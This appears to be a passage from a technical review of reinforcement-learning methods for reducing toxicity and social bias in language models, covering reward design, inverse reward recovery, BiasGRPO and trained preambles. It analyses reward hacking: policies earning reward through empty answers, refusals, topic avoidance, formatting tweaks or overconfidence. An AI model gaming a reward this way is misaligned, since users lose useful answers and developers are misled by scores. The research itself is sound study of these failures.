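For the test, each model received 4,000 held-out prompts, half of them toxic, and generated 20 continuations of each. Google's Perspective API, a different classifier from the one used in training, scored the continuations from 0 to 1, and those scoring 0.5 or more counted as toxic.

| Model | Toxic prompts: average worst score | Toxic prompts: at least one toxic continuation | Other prompts: at least one toxic continuation |
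|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.642 | 70.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-2 with further training on non-toxic text | 0.487 | 45.4% | 13.9% |
| Reinforce-Detoxify | 0.174 | 4.0% | 0.5% |

The percentages are high partly because each model had 20 chances per prompt to write something toxic. If all toxic prompts were equally risky, 70% would mean a 6% chance per continuation and 4% would mean a 0.2% chance, which is still nearly a thirtyfold drop. The separate classifier makes the result more convincing, but the reward classifier was trained on comments published by Google's Jigsaw unit, so it may share some of Perspective's mistakes.

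More recent work found similar drops in toxicity with other models. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) used PPO and a toxicity classifier to train six models with between 70 million and about a billion parameters. On a fixed set of risky prompts, 12% to 26% of the models' continuations were toxic before training, and most models ended at 2% or less. The same classifier probably supplied the rewards and measured the toxicity, so these results are weaker evidence than Faal's.

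Toxicity can also fall because the text gets worse, so a fair comparison of two methods holds toxicity fixed. *RL-IF* (2026) compares a method called RINSE with a baseline in this way. RINSE's text had a median perplexity of 43.4, against 50.5 for the baseline, though the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. (Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here GPT-2 Large, predicts a text, and fluent text usually scores lower.) RINSE's text was also more varied: 79% of its word pairs were distinct, against 72% for the baseline. None of these measures captures whether a text is useful to a reader, which matters little for continuing web pages but a lot for answering questions.

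### A corrector for an unchanged model

RLRE leaves the candidate frozen, and so does the method that Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*. Their *corrector* reads a draft by a frozen generator and rewrites it. It learns in a loop:

1. The generator writes several continuations of each prompt, and a classifier scores their toxicity.
2. The program forms pairs of continuations of the same prompt in which one is less toxic than the other.
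3. The corrector learns to turn the more toxic text into the less toxic one. Pairs with a large improvement and similar wording come up most often.
4. The corrector's own rewrites join the pool, and the loop repeats.

The corrector is trained to imitate better examples instead of following a policy gradient, so the method isn't quite reinforcement learning. But like RLRE, it needs only scores, without access to the generator's weights. In the toxicity test, the generator and the corrector were both GPT-2 Large, and the corrector revised each draft up to three times.

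| Method | Average worst score | At least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.3 |
| Direct training with PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| Direct training with Quark, another method based on reinforcement learning | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 |
| Corrector | 0.171 | 2.6% | 11.8 |
| Corrector with feedback on the kind of toxicity | 0.156 | 2.0% | 11.9 |

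The method in the last row used a more detailed signal than a single score. Perspective also scores traits such as profanity and attacks on identity, and the corrector was told which trait was worst in the current draft.

Freezing the generator therefore does not necessarily make detoxification weaker than direct training. But Perspective provided the scores for both training and final evaluation, so some of the improvement may be in Perspective's scores rather than in actual toxicity.

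The same corrector also worked on larger generators it had not been trained with. Toxicity fell from 0.383 to 0.027 for GPT-2 XL, from 0.182 to 0.025 for GPT-3, and from 0.275 to 0.023 for an instruction-trained GPT-3. The corrected scores are almost identical, which suggests that the final text depends mostly on the corrector. A user of GPT-3 might then be reading something closer to GPT-2's prose, but it's hard to tell because Welleck and colleagues report only toxicity for these larger generators.

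With a preamble writer, text quality should suffer less than with a corrector, because the candidate writes the final text. But the preamble has to prevent insults before the draft exists, while a corrector can read the draft and delete them. The corrector's 95% reduction is therefore probably an optimistic forecast for RLRE.

### Putting a toxicity score into RLRE

The substitution looks simple. If $T(c)$ is a classifier's toxicity score for the candidate's answer $c$, from 0 to 1, the judge's score in the RLRE loss becomes

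$$R(q,c)=1-T(c)$$

Nothing else in the pipeline has to change, and a classifier's scores would rarely tie.

However, an empty answer contains no abuse, so it earns the maximum reward of 1, which a useful answer can at best equal. The reward therefore needs a second score $H$ for helpfulness, also from 0 to 1, and the result depends on how the two scores are combined. The numbers below are invented. In the last column, the reward is $1-T$ for answers with $H \geq 0.65$ and 0 for the rest.

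| Answer | $T$ | $H$ | $1-T$ | $H(1-T)$ | $1-T$ if $H\ge 0.65$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Polite refusal | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Useful, plain | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Useful, with headings | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Useful but insulting | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Multiplying the scores ranks the empty answer last, but it makes the original attack work again. Removing all toxicity from the plain answer would raise its product only to 0.70, while adding headings raises it to 0.76. When toxicity is already low, a preamble writer trained on the product would mostly learn to change the layout.

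A threshold avoids this because helpfulness beyond 0.65 adds no reward. Adv-RM's attacker works under a similar rule. For RLRE, a sensible threshold would be slightly below the judge's score for the candidate's answer without a preamble. Scoring those answers would take up to 64,000 extra judge calls in the longest RLRE run, or about $250. A threshold isn't a complete fix, since a preamble could still lead the candidate to add headings that gain 0.10 and then drop 0.10 worth of content. The judge must also count a refusal as helpful when the user has asked for abuse.

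A KL penalty can keep a policy fluent without a helpfulness score, but it doesn't always prevent failure. The policy that Faal and colleagues trained had no helpfulness score and stayed fluent with the penalty, but repeated fragments of words when they removed it. Direct training can go wrong even with a penalty. In one run by Bou and colleagues, the reward was a poor estimate of the original toxicity reward, and the policy replied to prompts with scraps such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words but don't answer the prompt.

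RLRE is more vulnerable to this failure because its penalty applies only to the preamble, not to the answer. An instruction to decline every request is ordinary English, so it may incur little penalty, and the candidate may follow it perfectly.

The weight β also has to change with the scale. RLRE's loss pushes the log-ratio difference toward the reward gap divided by β, which was 67 nats for a gap of 2 points at $\beta=0.03$. Rewards of 0.95 and 0.60 are far apart for a toxicity score, but their gap of 0.35 gives a target of only $0.35/0.03$, or about 12 nats. The same fraction of the judge's nine-point range would be 3.15 points, giving a target of 105 nats. To restore the original strength, a developer could divide β by 9, giving 0.0033. Multiplying the toxicity reward by 9 has the same effect on the target and keeps the gradients at their old size, so the learning rate can stay the same.

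The case for restoring it is less clear. Twelve nats still multiply the odds of a preamble by about 117,000, and a tighter limit might keep the preambles readable. But two polite answers with toxicities of 0.02 and 0.05 differ by just 0.03, which corresponds to 1 nat at the old β. Most questions in RLRE's training data would probably produce gaps of this size, so the training set would also need prompts that provoke abuse.

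Reversing the sign of a detoxification reward trains a model to be more toxic. To generate toxic data, *Reverse Constitutional AI* (2026) describes using a reward model that scores the more toxic of two responses higher.

### When a classifier penalises the name of a group

The most serious problem is in the toxicity score, and a helpfulness threshold does not solve it. Faal and colleagues review evidence that toxicity classifiers often flag harmless text because it mentions a frequently attacked group, such as Muslim, Jewish, Black or Asian people. This is probably because abusive comments mention these groups so often that the classifier treats their names as signs of abuse.

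Suppose a classifier gives a friendly answer about a library a toxicity of 0.05 and an equally friendly one about a mosque 0.30. At $\beta=0.03$, the gap of 0.25 corresponds to about 8 nats, so training multiplies the odds of a preamble that makes the candidate avoid the subject by around 4,000. An instruction to speak generally and leave out religion would get this increase on many questions. The toxicity scores would improve, and a judge might still find the answers helpful.

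Faal and colleagues cite two analyses from 2021 in which detoxification increased bias against marginalised groups. Xu and colleagues found that detoxified models handled these groups' language worse, and Welbl and colleagues found that the models covered the groups and their dialects less. Stronger detoxification made the bias worse.

Reinforce-Detoxify tries to repair the classifier before any policy trains on it. Faal and colleagues started from BERT, a language model for analysing text, and trained it on six tasks using Jigsaw's 1.8 million comments. One task is to detect toxicity, another is to name its type, such as a threat or an insult, and the other four are to recognise mentions of gender, religion, race or ethnicity, and sexual orientation. The tasks share the same network except for a small output layer each. The network trained for two rounds on every task except toxicity detection,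 then for three more on all six. The hope is that a network trained to recognise mentions of Muslims, for example, as a separate task will be less likely to mistake them for abuse.

The extra tasks improved the classifier. Precision, the share of flagged comments that were toxic, rose from 83% to 89%, and the share of toxic comments it caught rose from 71% to 90%. But these are averages over all comments, and Faal and colleagues don't report the more relevant figure, the rate of false alarms on harmless comments that mention a group. Nothing in the training prevents the toxicity layer from using identity information, and the other tasks make that information easier to find.

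They then tested the policy on BOLD, a set of sentence openings from Wikipedia about different groups of people. The table shows how often at least one of 20 continuations was toxic, and the perplexity of the text.

| Prompts about | Toxic: GPT-2 | Toxic: Reinforce-Detoxify | Perplexity: GPT-2 | Perplexity: Reinforce-Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 52.5% | 2.2% | 71.2 | 77.7 |
| Men | 43.4% | 2.0% | 73.5 | 76.2 |
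| European Americans | 37.4% | 1.8% | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| African Americans | 44.7% | 1.8% | 83.4 | 78.2 |
| Asian Americans | 37.5% | 3.4% | 81.4 | 78.7 |
| Latino Americans | 43.0% | 2.0% | 81.1 | 74.2 |
| Religions | 45.3% | 2.0% | 71.2 | 95.1 |

Toxicity fell steeply for every group, and the gap between African Americans and European Americans nearly disappeared. Prompts about Asian Americans, which had produced one of the lowest toxicity rates, now produced the highest. Perplexity for religion rose by a third, possibly because the policy had started to avoid the subject, though there could be other causes.

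The test doesn't measure whether a continuation still talks about the group in the prompt, so it can't show whether the policy avoids groups. A policy that changed the subject after the word "Muslim" would get an excellent score. Faal and colleagues also compare their classifier with the ordinary one only on labelled comments. They don't train a policy on the ordinary classifier, so the five extra tasks may have contributed nothing to the low toxicity in the table.

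Anyone who tries RLRE on toxicity could run two checks with little extra work. The first is to ask the same questions with different groups named and count how often the answer still discusses the group. The second is to repeat the training with an ordinary classifier. Readable preambles would also help, because an instruction to avoid religion is easy to spot.

### Working back from behaviour to reward

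An auditor may instead start with a detoxified model whose developer hasn't disclosed the reward used to train it. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz and colleagues at Imperial College London used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward from models they had detoxified themselves, so they could compare the inferred reward with the one they had used.

They began with two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and used PPO to train them against a toxicity classifier. Then they treated the classifier as unknown and looked for a substitute reward $\hat R$ with a method called *max-margin* inverse reinforcement learning. In its classical form, the method treats the trained model as an expert and repeats three steps:

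1. Choose the reward weights under which the expert's average behaviour beats that of every rival found so far by the widest margin.
2. Produce a new rival that does well under those weights.
3. Stop once the new rival scores almost as well as the expert, or else add it to the list and start again.

For language models, the comparison comes down to pairs of outputs for the same prompt. One output, $o^+$, comes from the detoxified model and the other, $o^-$, from the model before detoxification. The recovered reward is $\hat R(o)=w^\top h(o)+b$, where $h(o)$ is the original model's internal representation of the text. Only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ change during training. With $x=\hat R(o^+)-\hat R(o^-)$, the loss is

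$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\max(-x,\,-2x)$$

The loss is −3 if the detoxified output scores 3 points higher than the toxic one and 6 if it scores 3 points lower, so a preference for the toxic output counts twice as much as an equal preference for the detoxified one. The experiments used heavier penalties, 5 for the smaller model and 10 for the larger.

Joselowitz and colleagues explicitly assume that the auditor can collect outputs from the trained model and that the representation $h$ can separate good outputs from bad ones. Their method also needs outputs from before the training, which a company might not release. And it assumes that the detoxified output in each pair is better, though the model often produced harmless text by luck before this training.

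The recovered rewards classified 84.2% of held-out comments correctly for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger, compared with 50% for guessing. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 85%.) Both did slightly better than the original classifier, which Joselowitz and colleagues count as a success but which is a warning for an auditor. The accuracy is measured against people's labels, so it shows that $\hat R$ detects toxicity well, not whether it copies the hidden reward. A faithful copy would also make the hidden reward's mistakes, and an auditor most wants to find those mistakes.

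It is also unclear how much the method learned from the model's behaviour. Each training round drew 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences from a pool of 1,500, the same size as the evenly split training set of labelled comments. If the labels helped decide which sentences served as good and bad examples, the high accuracy is less surprising.

The algorithm also produced 60 reward functions over 60 rounds of training, and at least eight of them classified comments about equally well while scoring them differently. Some mainly punished toxic text, and others mainly rewarded harmless text. The variety arises because many reward functions fit the same evidence, a problem that Skalse and colleagues analysed in general. Joselowitz and colleagues see the variety as a strength that reflects the range of human preferences, but this is hard to accept because a single classifier had trained the model.

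### The retraining test

A recovered reward should be able to replace the original in training. To test this, Joselowitz and colleagues retrained the models from before detoxification, using $\hat R$ as the reward. The table gives the probability of toxic output on RealToxicityPrompts, over 15 random seeds.

| Training | Pythia 70M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Before detoxification | 12.4% | 23.7% |
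| Original reward | 6.7% ± 0.4 | 22.2% ± 1.2 |
| Recovered reward | 6.2% ± 1.0 | 22.3% ± 0.6 |
| Reward recovered from a badly trained model | 16.5% ± 3.2 | 23.6% ± 0.5 |

For the smaller model, the recovered reward worked as well as the original, and both roughly halved toxicity. For the larger model, the original reward had hardly worked, so matching it is weak evidence for the method. The last row shows that the method depends on good demonstrations. When the original training had failed, the recovered reward made the smaller model more toxic than it had been at the start.

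Even the good retraining result may not show that the hidden reward was recovered, because any competent toxicity detector would probably lower toxicity by a similar amount, whether or not it resembled that reward. A useful control would be a reward with the same design, trained on labelled comments without access to the detoxified model. If that reward did equally well, the retraining test would not be evidence of recovery.

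### Keeping track of the doubt

Later methods change how the evidence enters the calculation. *IR³* puts one response from the trained model among $K$ responses from the original and trains a reward to pick it out. If the trained model is the original reweighted by $e^{R}$, the original's probabilities cancel, and the chance that response $j$ is the trained model's is

$$P(j)=\frac{e^{R(y_j)}}{\sum_k e^{R(y_k)}}$$

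With three original responses at a reward of 0 and the trained model's at 2, the chance is $e^2/(e^2+3)$, or 71%. This method allows for the original model sometimes producing harmless outputs by chance, and it needs only text, not probabilities. It recovers the hidden reward divided by β, plus an unknown constant for each prompt. We could make the same comparison on a frozen candidate with and without an RLRE preamble, but the result would be harder to interpret because a preamble needn't reweight answers in this way.

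Bou and colleagues, from the same Imperial group, keep a distribution of possible rewards. Each reward is again a weighted sum of the model's internal features. They start with a bell-shaped distribution over the weights, centered on zero, and update it with the Bradley–Terry formula, using pairs of outputs from before and after detoxification. They split the pairs into five batches, and the updated distribution from each batch is the starting point for the next. A wide final distribution means many rewards still fit the pairs.

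The final reward scored the detoxified output higher in 75% of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77% for an 8-billion-parameter one. On single texts, the larger model's reward was better at separating toxic from harmless, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.85 against 0.75. For a hidden reward based on helpfulness, the pair accuracy was about 73% at both sizes.

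Bou and colleagues measure uncertainty by the logarithm of the distribution's volume, which fell from −196 with one batch to −897 with five. They call this drop dramatic, but the smaller Llama model has 2,048 features, so the spread for each weight narrowed by about 16%. Exact Bayesian updating would give the same answer whether the data came in five parts or all at once, so the difference must come from extra data or from approximations in the calculation.

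The retraining test is more persuasive. Policies trained on the reward from the second to fifth batches reduced toxicity about as much as those trained on the original reward, and they wrote fluent text. Training on the reward from the first batch produced scraps such as "Edit. And". Pair accuracy would have done little to reveal this problem, because one-batch and five-batch rewards scored 76% and 75% in a direct comparison. Agreement on ordinary text was similarly uninformative for the small judges that Liu and colleagues trained.

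Bou and colleagues also use the spread of possible rewards to flag text where the estimate is unreliable. They inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts and tested how well different measures distinguished the affected outputs from clean ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the spread scored 0.86 to 0.88 and the toxicity classifier 0.55 to 0.58. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between the spread and a text's distance from the training data. Much of this follows from the algebra, because the variance of a weighted sum of features $\phi_i$ with independent weights is $\sum_i \sigma_i^2\phi_i^2$, which is a kind of squared distance. A simple detector of unusual text might do just as well without inferring any reward.

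Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, focus on the pairs that a recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. A second set of weights corrects these cases and has to separate the two outputs in each pair by a larger margin. They report that policies trained on the resulting reward are less toxic than those trained with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and close to those trained on the original reward. They also prove that the extra constraints rule out some of the rewards that previously fitted. The proof works for any constraint, including a false one. If the detoxified model wrote the more toxic output in some pair, the method would enforce the wrong order and could rule out the true reward.

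All these experiments had a known goal, so the researchers knew to check for toxicity. An auditor with a real model would have thousands of unlabelled weights and wouldn't know what to check for. A sharper test of recovery than accuracy is to swap the group mentioned in harmless sentences and score each version with both the hidden classifier and the recovered reward. If both lower the score by a similar amount when a sentence mentions a mosque, the method has found the reward that trained the model. If only the classifier does, the method has found a better toxicity detector but missed the classifier's bias.

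## Reducing social bias

A model can be polite and still rely on stereotypes, so lowering toxicity doesn't remove social bias. As with toxicity, nobody seems to have published a test in which reinforcement learning trains a preamble writer to reduce bias. Most of the relevant experiments train the answering model instead, as *BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) does.

They start from the premise that questions involving bias have no single correct answer. A program can check a maths solution, but there is no answer key for why there are more male than female chess grandmasters. One response might claim that women are worse at strategy, another might discuss how many girls take up chess, and a third might decline to answer. Most people would rank the first response last, but they might disagree about the other two. Training therefore relies on a scorer whose rankings are partly a matter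 of opinion.

### A reward model for bias

Reddy and colleagues built their scorer in four steps:

1. They collected 2,930 sentences from three tests of social bias: StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ).
2. They drew 9,000 sets of four sentences, and a language model picked the most and least biased sentence in each set. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet took turns, to dilute the weaknesses of any one model.
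3. A ranking algorithm turned these choices into a score from 0 to 1 for each sentence, with higher scores for less biased text.
4. A small language model, with about 0.1 billion parameters, learned to predict the scores.

Picking both extremes from a set of four is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because it determines the order within five of the six possible pairs. The scores at the two ends of the scale look sensible. A sentence about a chess player's strategic play scored 0.96, and one calling Arab people violent scored 0. Scores in the middle are more debatable. For example, a sentence about a parking attendant who is an inattentive parent scored 0.61, even though it describes one person and makes no claim about a group.

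To check the scorer, they compared its scores for 1,000 texts with the Perspective API's estimates of how strongly each text attacks someone's identity. The rank correlation was a modest 0.47, presumably after they reversed one of the scales, since one rises with bias and the other falls. The best existing scorer, trained on human labels, reached 0.38. Perspective is itself a classifier, so it and the new scorer may agree partly because both penalise harmless mentions of a group.

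### Scoring each answer against its group

The policy writes four answers to each prompt, and GRPO, the algorithm behind Advisor Models, scores each one against the group. Suppose the rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so the first advantage is

$$\frac{0.2-0.5}{0.224}\approx -1.34$$

and the others are about −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update makes the two better answers more likely and the two worse ones less likely.

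PPO instead uses a critic to predict the reward. If the critic predicted 0.7 here, training would discourage the answer that scored 0.6, even though that answer is better than the policy's average. In Reddy and colleagues' PPO run, the critic's error fell only from 0.25 to 0.21, so its predictions remained poor.

Comparing answers within a group helps most when a prompt produces only biased answers. Rewards of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 give the same four advantages as before, so the policy still learns which answer is least bad. But rewards of 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98 also give those advantages. Such small differences between good answers may just be scorer error, and GRPO amplifies them into full-strength updates.

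### What the training achieved

The main experiment used Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters that had not been trained on human feedback. About half of the 21,000 training prompts were questions that probe for bias, most of them written by language models, and nearly all the rest were the opening words of online comments. DPO trained the model on pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts, while PPO and GRPO used the new reward model.

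| Test | Phi-2 | DPO | PPO | BiasGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD, average toxicity | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, average toxicity | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| BBQ, correct answers | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| TruthfulQA, correct answers | 38.4% | 39.4% | 39.3% | 39.4% |

BiasGRPO did best on all three bias tests, and the differences are statistically significant. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, is used to check whether training damaged the model's knowledge. BiasGRPO answered about eight more questions correctly than Phi-2 did, which could be chance. This suggests that training didn't make the model worse on misconceptions, but the test doesn't measure general knowledge or usefulness.

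Two of the three bias tests measure toxicity, so the evidence on stereotypes comes from the third, BBQ. Each BBQ question describes a situation and offers three answers, typically two people and "can't be determined". Reddy and colleagues used only questions where the situation doesn't give enough information to choose a person, so "can't be determined" is always correct. All four models score below the 33% expected from random guessing. The reward model's training data also included sentences from BBQ, so BBQ is not a fully independent test.

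Much of BiasGRPO's lead comes from its choice of scorer. When Reddy and colleagues replaced their reward model with the one trained on human labels, GRPO and DPO had nearly the same toxicity on BOLD (0.0219 and 0.0222) and were close on RealToxicityPrompts (0.0223 and 0.0234). GRPO kept a clearer lead on BBQ, with 31.0% correct. Reddy and colleagues take this run as proof that GRPO works with any reasonable scorer, which is fair, but it also weakens the claim that the algorithm itself beats DPO.

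BBQ accuracy rose from 27.8% with groups of two answers per prompt to 37.8% with groups of eight, though the larger groups also gave the policy four times as much scored text to learn from. The weak result for pairs is a mild warning for RLRE, which compares only two preambles at a time. However, RLRE's loss, unlike GRPO's, takes into account the size of the gap between the two rewards.

A second experiment, with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, is more troubling. BiasGRPO again lowered toxicity on both tests, but BBQ accuracy fell from 48.7% to 47.2%, the worst result of any method, with declines for race, gender and religion. The same training run can therefore reduce toxicity while making stereotyping worse. Reddy and colleagues think the training data had too few BBQ-style questions for Llama to learn from, which might explain a lack of improvement but not a decline.

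Some of the improvement may also come from avoidance. When given a comment claiming that there was a jihadist in the White House, the BiasGRPO model changed the subject to a friend who had served in the US Army. When asked to fill a blank with "he/she", it wrote "the activist". Reddy and colleagues defend this as desirable because it avoids a forced choice of gender, but a user who needed a pronoun might disagree.

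Measurement is also a problem in other work that trains the model directly. In *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Zan and colleagues (2025) used DPO to teach a model to rewrite biased Chinese sentences. The BLEU score rose from 0.248 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.286. But BLEU measures how many short word sequences match a human rewrite, so an output that removes the bias in different words can score lower than one that copies most of the biased sentence.

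### Whether the scorer can be trusted

Reddy and colleagues validated their reward model with a single correlation across all kinds of identity. Ghazaryan and Dönmez show how much an average like that can hide. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading reward model, their results on StereoSet convert to the following shares:

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Anti-stereotyped text scored higher |
|---|---|---|
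| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All pairs | 2,123 | 49% |

The reward model favours gender stereotypes nearly two to one, but a developer who saw only the last row would conclude that it has almost no bias. The overall figure depends on how many pairs of each type the test contains, so a test with more gender pairs would make the same model look more biased. The figure for religion is uncertain because it rests on only 78 pairs.

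Testing gender separately doesn't solve the problem either. On WinoGender, which changes only the pronoun in a sentence, a reward model called ArmoRM-8B preferred the female version 51% of the time, close to an even split. On StereoSet, it preferred the anti-stereotyped text for gender only 33% of the time, the lowest share of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely. The tests measure different things, and a model that prefers "she" for nurses and "he" for engineers can still show no overall preference for either pronoun.

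A reward model can also avoid stereotypes by ignoring the context. InternLM2-7B preferred anti-stereotyped text in 59% of pairs, the best result of the five models, but it also ranked an irrelevant sentence above a relevant stereotyped one 56% of the time. A policy trained on it might learn to change the subject. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an instruction to continue the text, the preference for irrelevant sentences fell to 13%, but the preference for anti-stereotyped text also fell, to 45%, which made the model mildly biased.

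Ghazaryan and Dönmez also find that, for race and religion, the link between benchmark scores and stereotype avoidance disappears among models built on the same family of base models. A developer choosing a scorer probably learns more from its base-model family than from its benchmark rank, and would still need to test it on each type of bias. Ghazaryan and Dönmez didn't train any policies, so it is unknown how much of a scorer's bias a policy would learn.

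### What happens when one bias is removed

If a reward model favours gender stereotypes, the obvious repair is to subtract that preference from its score. *Reward Bias Substitution* tests this kind of repair on a different bias, the preference for long answers. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on the reward

$$\tilde R(x,y)=R_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100}$$

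where $R_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $n(y)$ the number of tokens in the answer, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda=8$, every 100 tokens cost 8 points. They ran each of three strengths four times, for 600 steps.

| Measure | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
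| Open-question accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model gave more wrong answers to open questions and stated slightly more confidence in them. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence did not change from before training, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to exploit the reward moved from length to confidence, which they call *bias substitution*.

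The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but the cause is less clear. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 points and higher confidence for only 4. The model may have done less useful work in its shorter answers. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly test whether the policy relied more on confidence to earn reward. The size of the drop in accuracy is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% at the strongest penalty. Sycophancy didn't change significantly.

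Their mathematical argument is more general. Suppose a reward is the sum of several features, each measured in standard deviations, and the starting model's answers follow a joint normal distribution. If developers remove one feature from the reward, the average of any other feature $j$ in the ideal policy's answers changes by

$$\Delta_j=-\frac{\rho_j}{\beta}$$

where $\rho_j$ is the correlation between feature $j$ and the removed feature in the starting model's answers. If longer answers tend to sound less confident, with a correlation of −0.5, then removing the reward for length raises confidence by half a standard deviation at $\beta=1$. The reward for confidence is the same as before. Rewarding length had been holding confidence down, and that effect is gone.

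A fixed set of test answers doesn't reveal this correlation, because the correlation depends on which model is being trained. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same repaired reward model, with the same test results, can lead to success with one starting model and harm with another. They therefore recommend training a policy on the repaired reward, or at least using the reward to select among a policy's answers, and then measuring features that the repair didn't target. They surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported information to rule out substitution.

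The formula isn't specific to length, so removing the reward for a social bias should have side effects too, though they needn't be harmful. If gender and religious stereotypes tend to appear in the same answers, their correlation is positive, and removing the reward for gender stereotypes reduces both. If they tend to appear in different answers, removing the reward for one increases the other.

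Experiments on reducing social bias have found both helpful and harmful side effects. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four debiasing methods to ten models, targeting race, gender, religion or profession one at a time. The score for the targeted category improved significantly in 20.6% of cases, while the score for an untargeted category worsened significantly in 31.5%. The score combines bias with coherence, so some of the declines reflect less coherent text rather than more stereotyping. For example, a model that is 90% coherent and picks the stereotype 60% of the time scores 72. If debiasing lowers these figures to 78% and 55%, the score falls to 70 even though the bias has shrunk.

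By contrast, *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports that debiasing three small, older models for gender and race also improved their scores for nationality, religion and physical appearance. Neither study used reinforcement learning on a reward model, so we still lack a direct test of bias substitution for social bias. I expect side effects to be common and their direction hard to predict, so developers should check each type of bias separately after training. BiasGRPO trained on 11 areas of bias, including age and disability, but its BBQ results cover only race, gender and religion.

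### Trained instructions for an unchanged model

The closest test of a trained instruction writer is FaIRMaker, which Xu, Fu and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Auto-Search and Refinement*. It targets gender bias and works in four steps:

1. A search program looks for strings of tokens that make one model more likely to give the better of two answers to a question about gender.
2. A judge compares answers with and without each string, and the program keeps the strings that help.
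3. ChatGPT rewrites the strings, which are mostly nonsense, as readable instructions suited to each question.
4. A 3-billion-parameter model learns to do this rewriting by itself.

The resulting writer adds an instruction to each user's question, and the answering model stays unchanged. Unlike RLRE's generators, the writer learns by imitating ChatGPT's rewrites, not from rewards based on the final answers.

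The table shows a measure of gender bias on BBQ questions where the context does settle the answer. Lower figures mean less bias.

| Answering model | No instruction | Fixed fairness prompt | FaIRMaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-Alpaca | 1.07 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Llama2-Chat | 2.23 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2 | 4.64 | 5.04 | 2.93 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.21 | 1.75 | 0.69 |

FaIRMaker reduced bias in all four models, whereas a fixed prompt increased it in two. The reductions for the Qwen models in this table were 37% and 43%, although Xu and colleagues write that bias fell by at least half. For Llama2-Chat, the fixed prompt did almost as well as FaIRMaker. Quality scores on ordinary tasks fell by at most 0.05 points on a five-point scale, though language models rather than people gave those scores.

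Xu and colleagues also compared FaIRMaker with direct training by DPO. DPO reduced bias more on questions like those in the training data, but it did worse than FaIRMaker on BBQ and harmed ordinary answers. Combining FaIRMaker's instructions with DPO training worked best.

Another result is relevant to RLRE's unreadable preambles. Llama2-Alpaca's answers beat its original answers 43% of the time with the raw nonsense strings, and 56% of the time when the strings were rewritten as readable instructions. The rewriting also adapted the instruction to each question, which may explain part of the gain, but readability at least didn't prevent it.

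The method needed for a reinforcement learning version already exists. *PRL* (2025) trains a prompt generator on the results of a frozen model, much as RLRE does, but for general tasks. It would be easy to replace its reward with a bias score, but hard to find one worth optimising.

### The case for and against preambles

Preambles suit the many developers who build on a model they can't retrain. If a preamble does harm, deleting it restores the original model, whereas undoing BiasGRPO means going back to an earlier copy of the weights. An auditor can also read a preamble and object to a specific line. A preamble can also be tailored to each question, whereas a fixed one can introduce irrelevant material. One fixed preamble that Xu and colleagues tested, about a man named Austin who became a dental hygienist, made a model bring up Austin when a user asked what a credit card was.

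But reading an instruction doesn't reveal what it will do. In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), two instructions that an auditor would probably have approved made GPT-3.5's programs more biased. The model's bias score rose from 60.6% to 72.7% when it was told to think step by step and ensure fairness. When it was also told that it was a fair and impartial developer, the score was 68.7%, and its score for age bias rose from 31% to 48%.

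Preambles may also make a model's answers more cautious without making it treat people more fairly. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini gave anti-stereotyped answers to 27% of BBQ samples by default and 4% when prompted to reason step by step. With that prompt, the model may have answered "can't be determined" instead, which is correct only when the evidence is missing. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that no prompting strategy consistently removed the link between Llama 3 8B's original biases and its biases after prompting.

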